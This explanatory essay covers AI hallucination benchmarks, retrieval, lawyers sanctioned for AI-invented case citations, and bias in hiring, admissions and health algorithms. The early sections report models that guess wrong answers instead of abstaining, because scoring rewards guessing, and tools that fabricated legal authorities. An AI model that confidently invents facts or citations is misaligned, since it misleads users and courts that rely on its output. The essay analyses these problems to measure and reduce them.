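Some evaluations have begun to penalize errors, using a simpler rule than the one Kalai and colleagues propose. In 2026, Anthropic reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same rule in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. This rule sets the confidence threshold at 50 percent, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Neither measure varies the threshold to test whether a model adjusts. No major benchmark appears to have adopted the full proposal, which is to test models at several thresholds and state them in the questions.

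Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science and mathematics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- Net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. It runs from −100 to 100.
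- Hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which includes incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting led the table with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The difference implies that, of every 100 questions, it got 79 right and about 12 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of the 21 questions it did not get right, or about 57 percent. Since the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent. Most of its answers were correct, but when it failed to give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of a partial answer or none.

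Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent, so they gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. They must also have given fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, which had the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64) at different settings. A model with a 4 percent hallucination rate would score above 64 if it answered more than about 65 percent of the questions correctly.

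Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm an error does. The table below shows Fable 5.2's results under heavier penalties for errors, and how accurate a model with a 4 percent hallucination rate would have to be to match them.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2's score | Accuracy needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 68% |
| 3 | 43 | 49% |
| 9 | −29 | 5% |

With a penalty of 9, almost any model that abstains as readily as Gemini 4 would score higher. This assumes that Fable 5.2 would answer the same questions under a heavier penalty, but it might abstain more if the question included the penalty.

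A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. A model that answered five easy questions correctly and declined the other 95 would have a rate of zero.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. The top score is now 67, even though version 1.1, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. At the launch of version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the two sets differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public questions. The questions are deliberately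 hard, so the error rate on everyday questions may be very different.

### What search fixes

Many of the facts in such a test are easy to look up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. This can supply facts missing from the training data, such as a little-known person's birthday, and facts that have changed since training ended.

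Retrieval does not change how answers are scored, however. If the search finds nothing useful, a model that gets no credit for abstaining still scores better by guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Search also does little to prevent errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting letters. And a model needs some knowledge to search well. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model answering a programmer's question about "MCP" should look up "Model Context Protocol", a way of connecting models to other software, and not "Multi Client Persistence".

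The model can also misuse the passages it receives. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, some with texts that contradicted each other or lacked the answer. Without special instructions, the models hallucinated on 30 to 50 percent of the questions. Telling them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut this to between 0 and 6 percent, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then declined one of the ten answerable questions.

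Hintsanen also tried an automatic filter that blocked an answer if it changed when the model was asked again or in different words, or if it had little connection with the supplied text. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it let through 70 percent of the answers to questions with contradictory sources. The models had picked one source and repeated its claim consistently. The same weakness could affect the check that Kalai and colleagues tried, since two matching answers can both be wrong. Hintsanen's percentages are rough because there were only ten questions of each kind.

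Commercial legal research tools also hallucinate. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found rates of 17 to 33 percent in tools that use retrieval. Those figures predate the latest models, but lawyers using such tools still got into trouble in 2026.

### Invented cases in court

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers $5,000 in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

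Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings on such filings. It lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90 percent of them written that year. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

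The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, though more careful checking by lawyers would have the same effect.

The recent figures, including those for 2026, will probably rise as older cases come to light. The 2026 numbers add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the earlier ones during 2026.

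The database does not measure how often models invent cases. Charlotin explains that it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so a rate cannot be calculated. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

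Individual hallucinations can still do serious damage. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. On 28 April alone, American courts penalised lawyers over invented cases; the lawyers had used CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé, which are both made for legal work.

Invented cases are the easiest legal hallucinations to catch. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a program that compares every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. But the program cannot check whether a real case supports the argument, and Charlotin's database contains many false quotations from real cases and misstatements of what they decided. Hicks also cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on rulings that courts had since set aside,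 or conceded points that their client did not need to concede.

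## How did Amazon's recruiting tool learn to mark down women?

In 2014 Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' résumés, and by early 2017 it had given up. Nearly everything publicly known about them comes from one Reuters article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). It describes what the programs did to women's résumés but is much vaguer about how they learned to do it. The usual explanation, that most of the résumés the programs learned from came from men, is correct only for some kinds of model.

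### The Reuters story

Dastin spoke to five unnamed people familiar with the project. They said a team in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering office, eventually around a dozen people, set out to write software that would search the web for people worth recruiting. Some said it gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One said the hope was to feed in 100 résumés, get the best five back and hire those people. Amazon was about to grow very fast, with its workforce more than tripling between June 2015 and the time of the article, to 575,700.

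The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received those résumés over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software development and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. One source said the system favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

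Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to particular terms, but the sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. A model that loses one proxy can often use another. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. By early 2017, executives had lost hope and the company had disbanded the team. One source said that a much reduced version survived for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

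Later accounts have simplified this. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, says Amazon dropped the project after just a year, when the discrimination became clear. In Dastin's account, Amazon noticed the problem at roughly that point but gave up later. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gets the dates right but gives the risk of further discrimination as the only reason for the shutdown. A reader of either version would think the tool worked apart from its bias, but Dastin's sources said it also failed at its basic job.

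### Did recruiters use it?

Dastin's sources said Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied on its rankings alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates." It did not elaborate, and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if Amazon does not count looking at a recommendation as evaluating the candidate.

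The denial was probably a late addition. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) appears to reproduce an earlier version of the same text, in which Amazon declines to comment on the tool and says only that it is committed to diversity and equality. Nobody in either version identifies a woman who lost a job because of the tool, and nobody has estimated how many there might have been.

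Amazon never published the models, their weights, the résumés or any test results, and it did not disclose how many of its technical staff were women. Most importantly, none of the sources said what label the models had learned to predict. It could have been who got an interview, who got a job or, as in some later hiring models, who performed well. There may also have been no label, if the models only measured how similar a new résumé was to old ones.

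### How a word gets a negative weight

An invented example shows how a word like "women's" can come to count against an applicant. Over ten years, 900 men and 100 equally able women applied to a company, which hired 180 of the men (20 percent) and 10 of the women (10 percent). The word "women's" appears on 40 of the women's résumés and on none of the men's. The recruiters ignored the word, so they hired women with and without it at the same rate, 4 of the 40 and 6 of the other 60.

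A developer now trains a logistic regression to predict which applicants the company hired. The developer leaves out the applicants' sex and uses only one feature, whether the résumé contains "women's".

| Résumé | Applicants | Hires | Hiring rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 40 | 4 | 10% | −2.20 |
| Without it | 960 | 186 | 19.4% | −1.43 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of hires divided by rejections, so the first row is ln(4/36) and the second is ln(186/774). The model's starting value is the second row, −1.43, and the weight on the word is the first row minus the second, −0.77.

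Training reaches this weight through many small corrections. Of the 40 résumés that contain the word, the four from women the company hired raise the weight and the 36 from women it rejected lower it, until the model predicts four hires from this group, as many as the company made.

A weight of −0.77 on the word "women's" cuts the odds of being hired by more than half. An applicant who would otherwise score 50 percent scores 32 percent if the résumé includes the word. The same penalty would apply to a man who had coached a women's football team.

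The word gets a negative weight in this example because it reveals the applicant's sex, which affected the recruiters' decisions. No recruiter objected to the word itself. If the developer adds a column for sex, being a woman gets a weight of −0.81 and the word's weight goes to zero, because the company hired 10 percent of women whether or not they used the word.

Leaving out the column also changes which women are marked down. The 60 women without the word on their résumés now score 19.4 percent, the same as the men, while the other 40 score 10 percent. On average the women score 15.6 percent, 3.8 points less than the men, compared with the recruiters' gap of 10 points. More proxies bring the model closer to the recruiters' gap, and Amazon's models had about 50,000 terms available. If 30 of those 60 women had attended a women's college, and the model had that as a second feature, the gap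 would grow to 6.8 points.

### Would a shortage of women be enough?

In the example, the weight came from the difference in hiring rates, not from men sending 90 percent of the résumés. If the same people applied and the company hired 20 percent of the women, as it did of the men, it would hire 8 of the 40 applicants with "women's" on their résumés and 192 of the 960 without it. Both rates are 20 percent, so the weight would be zero. It would still be zero if only one applicant in a hundred were a woman, because a model that predicts hiring compares rates, which don't depend on the size of each group.

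Small numbers make the weight less reliable. Even if the company treats everyone alike and hires 20 percent of applicants on average, it will by chance hire four or fewer of those 40 women about 8 percent of the time, which would give the word a weight of about −0.8 or lower. About 9 percent of the time it will hire 12 or more of them, and the weight will be positive. Chance could easily explain one penalised word in one of 500 models, but it is a poor explanation for a word, two colleges and a group of verbs that all worked against women, unless the sources mentioned only the terms that did.

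A shortage of women is enough if the model has a different task, which is to score how closely a new résumé resembles past ones. A simple model of this kind needs only the share of past résumés that contain each term. Call that share f. A new résumé that contains the term gets ln(f) added to its score, and one that lacks it gets ln(1 − f), so including the term changes the score by

ln(f) − ln(1 − f)

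The word "women's" appears on 4 percent of the company's 1,000 past résumés, so adding it to a résumé changes the score by ln(0.04) − ln(0.96), or −3.18. The calculation does not use the company's decisions.

Any rare word lowers such a score, including words that have nothing to do with sex. To see why women do worse as a group, suppose that 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women write "executed" on their résumés, while 20 percent of men and 40 percent of women write "supported". Among 900 men and 100 women, "executed" is on 38 percent of résumés and "supported" is on 22 percent. Using "executed" changes the score by −0.49, and using "supported" changes it by −1.27. With 500 men and 500 women, both verbs would be on 30 percent of résumés and would have the same effect. The model gives a higher score to "executed" only because more of the past applicants were men.

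The next table shows the effect of the word "women's" in three kinds of model. In every case, the word appears on 40 percent of women's résumés and none of the men's. The scales differ between models, so numbers can be compared within a row but not within a column.

| What the model scores | 900 men and 100 women, hiring rates of 20% and 10% | 900 men and 100 women, both at 20% | 500 men and 500 women, both at 20% |
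|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hired | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Resemblance to past applicants | −3.18 | −3.18 | −1.39 |
| Resemblance to past hires | −3.84 | −3.18 | −1.39 |

The −1.39 in the last column is the penalty for any term found on a fifth of résumés, and a term equally common among men would get the same penalty. A resemblance model marks women down when they are scarce, so gathering more of their résumés would help. More résumés from the same company would not help with a model that predicts hiring, because it marks women down when the company hired them at a lower rate.

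### Which kind of model did Amazon build?

Dastin writes that Amazon's models learned by "observing patterns in resumes submitted to the company", and he attributes the bias to most of those résumés coming from men. That explanation works only if the models in some way scored applicants by their resemblance to earlier ones, so his article suggests this design. Goodman also interprets the tool this way, writing that the software received data about the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers and looked for others like them, which was almost certain to reproduce the makeup of the workforce.

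Privacy International instead says the tool learned from Amazon's previous hiring decisions. The only source it lists is the Reuters article, which does not say that.

The article's sources said the algorithms learned to give little significance to skills common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. The simplest resemblance model would do the opposite: if 95 percent of past résumés listed programming, the term would be one of the most valuable, worth +2.94. A model that predicts hiring would give it little weight, because most of the rejected applicants could program too. But a developer can also make a resemblance model discount common terms, as search engines do, so this detail does not establish which kind of model Amazon used.

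Amazon planned to find candidates on the web, so its model may instead have learned to distinguish the company's past hires from people in a wider pool. Suppose again that the invented company hires men and women at the same rate, so that "women's" is on 4 percent of its hires' résumés. If half the people in the pool are women, the word is on 20 percent of the résumés there. Its weight is then ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.20/0.80), or −1.79. Although this model has a hiring label and no recruiter treated a woman unfairly, it still penalises the word because most of the women in the pool never applied.

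Dastin's article is good evidence that Amazon's models penalised signs that an applicant was a woman. Several people described the problem, and Amazon declined to comment, though it had every reason to correct a false account. The article is not evidence that Amazon's recruiters had preferred men to equally able women. They may have done, but the models could have learned to penalise those signs even if the recruiters hadn't. People often cite the case as an example of a model copying prejudiced decisions, but it doesn't show that this happened.

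### St George's Hospital Medical School

The source of the bias is much clearer at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, because its program was written to copy the people who selected applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, began work on it in the 1970s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow admissions assessors screened applications, then wrote rules to imitate their method. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. The first round of selection mattered a great deal because the assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper, and around 70 percent of those interviewed received an offer.

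Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the program in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal. Franglen modified it until, in 1979, its results correlated 90 to 95 percent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program used this in its score and gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview regardless of academic record.

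In December 1986, two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found that the program sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

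Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that he found out when he passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and noticed questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the applicant to a non-white woman, the score became 37. High scores were bad, and Evans told him that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the inquiry's two penalties, 15 and 3, so the scores Collier published from memory 34 years later fit the inquiry's figures well.

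Collier had in effect run a paired-résumé audit with a single applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed thousands of résumés to measure discrimination by employers, because an employer may respond differently to the same résumé on another day. A program with fixed rules gives the same résumé the same score every time, so one pair can prove that a penalty exists, but it can't show how many people the penalty affects.

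Anyone could also read the penalties in the program, whereas in Amazon's models they were spread across thousands of terms. People at the school noticed them. Collier cites an internal memo showing that Evans raised concerns in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. IEEE Spectrum reports that when other staff reviewed the program and questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

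The school, however, said it had no idea the program took race into account, and that nobody had raised this when the program came up for review, according to *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995). The commission criticised many of the staff for not knowing what was in the program, and those who did know for failing to report it. It published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

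### How many applicants lost an interview?

Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. According to Younge, the commission found that up to 60 "non-Caucasian" applicants may have lost an interview in one year. The two accounts differ on whether the figure includes white women and whether it applies to every year, so multiplying it by the program's four years of use would be risky.

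Sixty people is 3 percent of the applicants, but the school interviewed only about a quarter of applicants, roughly 500 people, so up to 12 percent of the interviews may have gone to someone else. If 70 percent of the 60 would have received an offer after an interview, the same rate as other interviewees, up to 42 people a year missed out on an offer because of the program.

This was hard to see from the makeup of the student body, which made the school look fair to minorities. About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, and Lowry and Macpherson note that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Younge explains that many of the people St George's had turned down got the grades they needed and entered through clearing, the system that fills leftover places after the exam results. Of the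 school's "non-Caucasian" entrants, 37 percent came in this way, compared with 11 percent of "Caucasian" entrants.

### Did the program copy the panel's bias?

Lowry and Macpherson conclude from the correlation of 90 to 95 percent that the program only reproduced existing bias and added none of its own. This is plausible because Franglen built the program from the assessors' own choices, but the level of agreement does not prove it.

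Suppose the panel was fair and the program refused interviews to 60 people because of their race or sex, giving their places to 60 others. The program and the panel would disagree about 120 of the 2,000 applicants and agree about the other 94 percent. They would agree just as often if the program was fair and the panel had unfairly refused 60 people. Agreement of 90 to 95 percent is therefore consistent with a program that copied the panel's bias, added its own or had none. Even a program that rejected everybody would agree with the panel about 75 percent of the time.

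This calculation treats the published figure as the share of matching decisions, as IEEE Spectrum does. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation, but a correlation across all applicants has the same weakness. In 1979, both the program and the school's assessors graded that year's applicants. The school could have compared the two sets of grades separately for women and for people with non-European names, which would have shown whether the program treated them worse than the assessors did.

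Collier recalls that when he told Franglen the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." If Franglen meant the program, he or someone else had already reduced its penalties, so at some point it must have differed from the panel it was supposed to copy.

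## Does biased data always produce a biased algorithm?

A model trained on a biased employer's records can end up favouring the group that the employer treated worse, so the common saying "bias in, bias out" isn't always true. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that whether this happens depends mainly on the label and on whose outcomes the records contain. A program that copies past decisions, like the one at St George's, will copy their bias too, but a model that predicts how well people perform once they have the job may reverse it.

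### One set of managers, three models

In an invented example, many applicants from two groups, A and B, have identical résumés. In each group, a third of the applicants have a 0.4 chance of succeeding in the job, a third have a 0.6 chance and a third have a 0.8 chance. The résumés do not show which chance an applicant has, but hiring managers can tell from an interview. They hire applicants from group A whose chance is above 0.5, but hire applicants from group B only if their chance is above 0.7.

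The managers therefore hire two-thirds of group A, whose chances average 0.7, and one-third of group B, who all have a chance of 0.8. A developer can use the company's records to train at least three models.

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People the company hired | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The hiring decision | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 |
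| Being hired and then succeeding | All applicants | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The first model scores group B higher and the other two score group A higher, although all three learned from the same biased decisions. The first model isn't fair either, because the true average is 0.6 for both groups, yet it ranks every B applicant with this résumé above every A applicant with the same résumé.

### Why the bias reverses

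Rambachan and Roth's result depends on three conditions. The data have selective labels, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The managers discriminate by taste, which means they treat hiring someone from group B as a drawback in itself and so set a higher bar for that group. The managers also know something relevant that the data omit, in this case what they learned in the interview.

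Let μ be the average chance of success for people with a given résumé in a given group, and let u be the difference between that average and the managers' better-informed estimate for one applicant. The bar is c for group A and c + τ for group B, so τ measures the bias. The managers hire someone from group B if μ + u is at least c + τ. The average success rate among the people they hire from that group is

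μ + E[u | u ≥ c + τ − μ]

The second term is the average of u among the people who clear the bar. Raising the bar removes those with the lowest u, so the average cannot fall. In the example, where u is −0.2, 0 or 0.2, the average is 0.1 among hires from group A and 0.2 among hires from group B.

By the reversal theorem, as the managers become more biased against group B, the model's prediction for group B rises or stays the same, and its prediction for group A does not change. The prediction for group B can stay the same because a slightly higher bar may not exclude anyone new. The result also holds if the managers make random errors of judgement, under a mild condition on how those errors are distributed.

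The theorem compares a more biased employer with a less biased one. It does not guarantee that group B will end up ahead of group A, because that also depends on other differences between the groups. The theorem also applies to favouritism. If an employer lowers its hiring standard for a group, the people it hires from that group will perform worse on average, and the model will give the group lower scores.

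When the label is the hiring decision, the algorithm learns the managers' bias, because a higher bar for group B means that they hire a smaller share of it. The same happens when the label is "hired and then succeeded", because everyone the higher bar excludes counts as a failure, whatever their real chance of success was. Rambachan and Roth call these results bias inheritance. In both cases the managers' bias changes the labels, whereas in the reversal it changes only which people are in the training data.

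A developer may not be allowed to give the model a column for group membership. In the example, a model without that column would score everyone with this résumé the same, so it would neither reverse nor inherit the bias. Removing the column changes nothing if other features reveal the group perfectly, but if they reveal it imperfectly, the effect can reach the wrong people. Suppose the higher bar mostly excludes B applicants whose résumés are typical of group A. The recorded success rate for such résumés then rises, and most of the people who benefit belong to group A.

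### A simulation with police searches

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on data from New York's stop-and-frisk program, under which police officers stopped, questioned and sometimes searched people on the street. In this setting, bias produces more data on the disadvantaged group. Officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion and so find contraband less often. A model trained on the results of these searches will rate Black pedestrians as less risky.

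The data covered more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. Rambachan and Roth kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people and split them at random into two parts. They trained a logistic regression on the first part to predict whether an officer would find contraband. Its features were race, the officer's stated reason for the stop, and details such as age, build, time and place.

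They then used these predictions to "undo" some searches in the second part, treating people as if they had not been searched when their predicted chance of carrying contraband was below a threshold. They simulated more bias by lowering the threshold for Black people. They kept half of the searches each time, but varied Black people's share of those from 80 to 95 percent. Finally, they trained new models without the officers' stated reasons, which represented information that an officer has but the data lack.

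As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results put fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained to predict the search itself, or a search that found contraband, put more of them there. The theory therefore works with real features and limited data. But Rambachan and Roth created the bias using the kind of threshold the theory assumes, so the simulation does not show that real officers discriminate this way.

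### When reversal fails

Reversal depends on an unbiased measure of performance. Suppose the managers' bias in the hiring example stays the same, but supervisors overlook some of group B's successes. If they overlook one in ten, group B's recorded success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.72, just above group A's 0.7. If they overlook one in five, it falls to 0.64, and the model will prefer group A.

Counting rejected applicants as failures also prevents reversal, as the third model in the table shows. Li and colleagues describe this as a common way to build a screening model. It is convenient because it gives every applicant a label, but it assumes the recruiters were right about everyone they rejected.

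The theorem assumes that the model has unlimited data, but a company may also have hired too few people from one group. If it has hired only ten people from group B, each with a 0.8 chance of success, there is about a 12 percent chance that six or fewer will succeed, which would put the group's observed success rate below 0.7. If the managers require a chance of success above 0.8, they will hire nobody from group B. The records will then contain no evidence about how its members perform, and the model must rely on what it learned from group A.

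Finally, the managers must have useful information that the model lacks. If they choose at random among people with the same résumé, 60 percent of the people they hire from each group will succeed, however few they hire from group B. A model trained on performance would then score the groups equally. Rambachan and Roth also warn that other forms of discrimination, such as stereotyping or judging one group less accurately, may give different results.

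### When the label measures the wrong thing

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from health care. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that sicker patients usually cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

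The reason was unequal access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their care costs more. If two equally ill patients have care costs of $10,000 and $8,000 a year, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first as needier. This can happen without anyone making a prejudiced decision about either patient, and predicting cost more accurately would not help.

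According to an account of the study on the reference site Longterm Wiki, the program automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored in the 97th percentile or above. Those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could join if their doctors agreed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

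Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined a patient's predicted cost with their predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86 percent.

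In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that a model meant to predict job performance may instead predict supervisors' reviews. They add that a decision can change the outcome being predicted. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise costs while improving health. Similarly, a manager who gives some new employees better assignments could make a prediction about them come true.

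### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

An algorithm can inherit some bias and still be less biased than the people it replaces. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) attributes this to inconsistent human decisions. In the model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two types of candidate to interview. One type is more likely to pass, but the recruiter prefers the other. Moods, distractions and other chance factors sometimes lead the recruiter to pick the stronger candidate anyway, and each such choice works like a small experiment.

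Suppose the stronger type of candidate passes 60 percent of interviews and the favoured type passes 30 percent. Out of 100 choices between the two, the recruiter picks the stronger candidate 40 times and the favoured one 60 times. The records will show 24 successes for the stronger type and 18 for the favoured type. If everyone the recruiter didn't pick is counted as a failure, an algorithm trained on these totals will pick the stronger type every time.

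If the recruiter is more consistent and picks the stronger candidate only 20 times, the totals are 12 and 24. The algorithm will then always pick the favoured type, which is worse than the recruiter, who gave the stronger candidate one interview in five. In this example, the algorithm corrects the bias only if the recruiter picks the stronger candidate more than one time in three. The greater the difference in ability, the less inconsistent the recruiter has to be.

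Cowgill's result is compatible with the inheritance theorem. A more biased recruiter gives the algorithm less favourable data about the stronger type, as Rambachan and Roth predict, but the algorithm may still choose that type more often than the recruiter did. This mechanism does not help a group that is only as good as the favoured one. If both types pass equally often, the algorithm will always choose the type the recruiter chose more often, even if the recruiter's preference was mild.

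### Cowgill's field experiment

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested an algorithm at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer, and had coded all other applicants as failures. This label should pass on the recruiters' bias, according to Rambachan and Roth's reasoning.

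The algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants over roughly a year and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Recruiters screened the other half as usual, along with everyone the algorithm had scored lower. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

Recruiters interviewed about half of the 800 without help from the algorithm. Automatic interviews raised that share by 30 percentage points, adding people whom the algorithm approved and the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill estimated how these extra candidates did by dividing the increase in offers by the increase in interviews. They passed 37 percent of the time, so the company made about 11 more offers for every 100 approved applicants. The extra candidates accepted about 87 percent of their offers and,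 once hired, outperformed their colleagues on a measure based on how much code they wrote and deleted.

The extra successes came mostly from candidates without the usual advantages, such as a degree from an elite college, a referral or previous experience. Cowgill also lists women and racial minorities among those who gained, but the March 2020 draft gives no figures for them. Its sections on differences between candidates and on the role of inconsistency contain only headings. The draft is therefore better evidence that the algorithm found good candidates the recruiters had missed than that it reduced discrimination by race or sex.

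The algorithm also could not reject anyone in the experiment. The experiment tested the effect of adding an algorithm's choices to those of a company's recruiters, so it cannot show which candidates the company would have lost if the algorithm had done all the screening.

Cowgill also points out that an algorithm may give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced candidates, if recruiters penalised it more heavily. A negative weight on a word like "women's", as in Amazon's tool, is therefore evidence of bias in the model, but it does not show whether women would have done better with the recruiters.

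### Interviewing unfamiliar applicants

A model trained on outcomes can still exclude people. Li and colleagues trained a résumé screener on a company's hires, not on its recruiters' choices, but it would have cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews by more than half.

This does not contradict the reversal theorem, which compares biased recruiters with unbiased ones, not a model with recruiters. But one of the theorem's conditions, that recruiters see useful signs of ability that the data omits, probably did not hold. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If they had seen such signs, the strict recruiters should have picked stronger candidates, but their picks were no more likely to get the job than those of lenient recruiters.

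The model also had fewer than 30 successful examples from Black and Hispanic applicants, because the company hired only about 530 of the applicants and fewer than 5 percent of its hires were from these groups.

Li and colleagues' remedy was a second model that values learning about unfamiliar kinds of applicant. It adds an exploration bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B

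B is larger for applicants whose features are unusual among the people the company has already interviewed. If x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list and V measures how much the features varied in past interviews, then B = √((x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄)).

Suppose the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, whether an applicant attended a community college, and 100 of 2,000 past interviewees had. The bonus, including the factor of 1.96, is 0.19 for an applicant who attended one and 0.01 for one who did not. If their predicted chances are 0.10 and 0.20 respectively, their scores are 0.29 and 0.21, and the model interviews the community-college applicant. After 300 more interviews with community-college applicants, the bonuses are 0.09 and 0.02. If the predictions have not changed, the scores are 0.19 and 0.22, and the model no longer prefers the community-college applicant. The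 model thus favours applicants from rarely interviewed groups at first, but continues to do so only if they do well.

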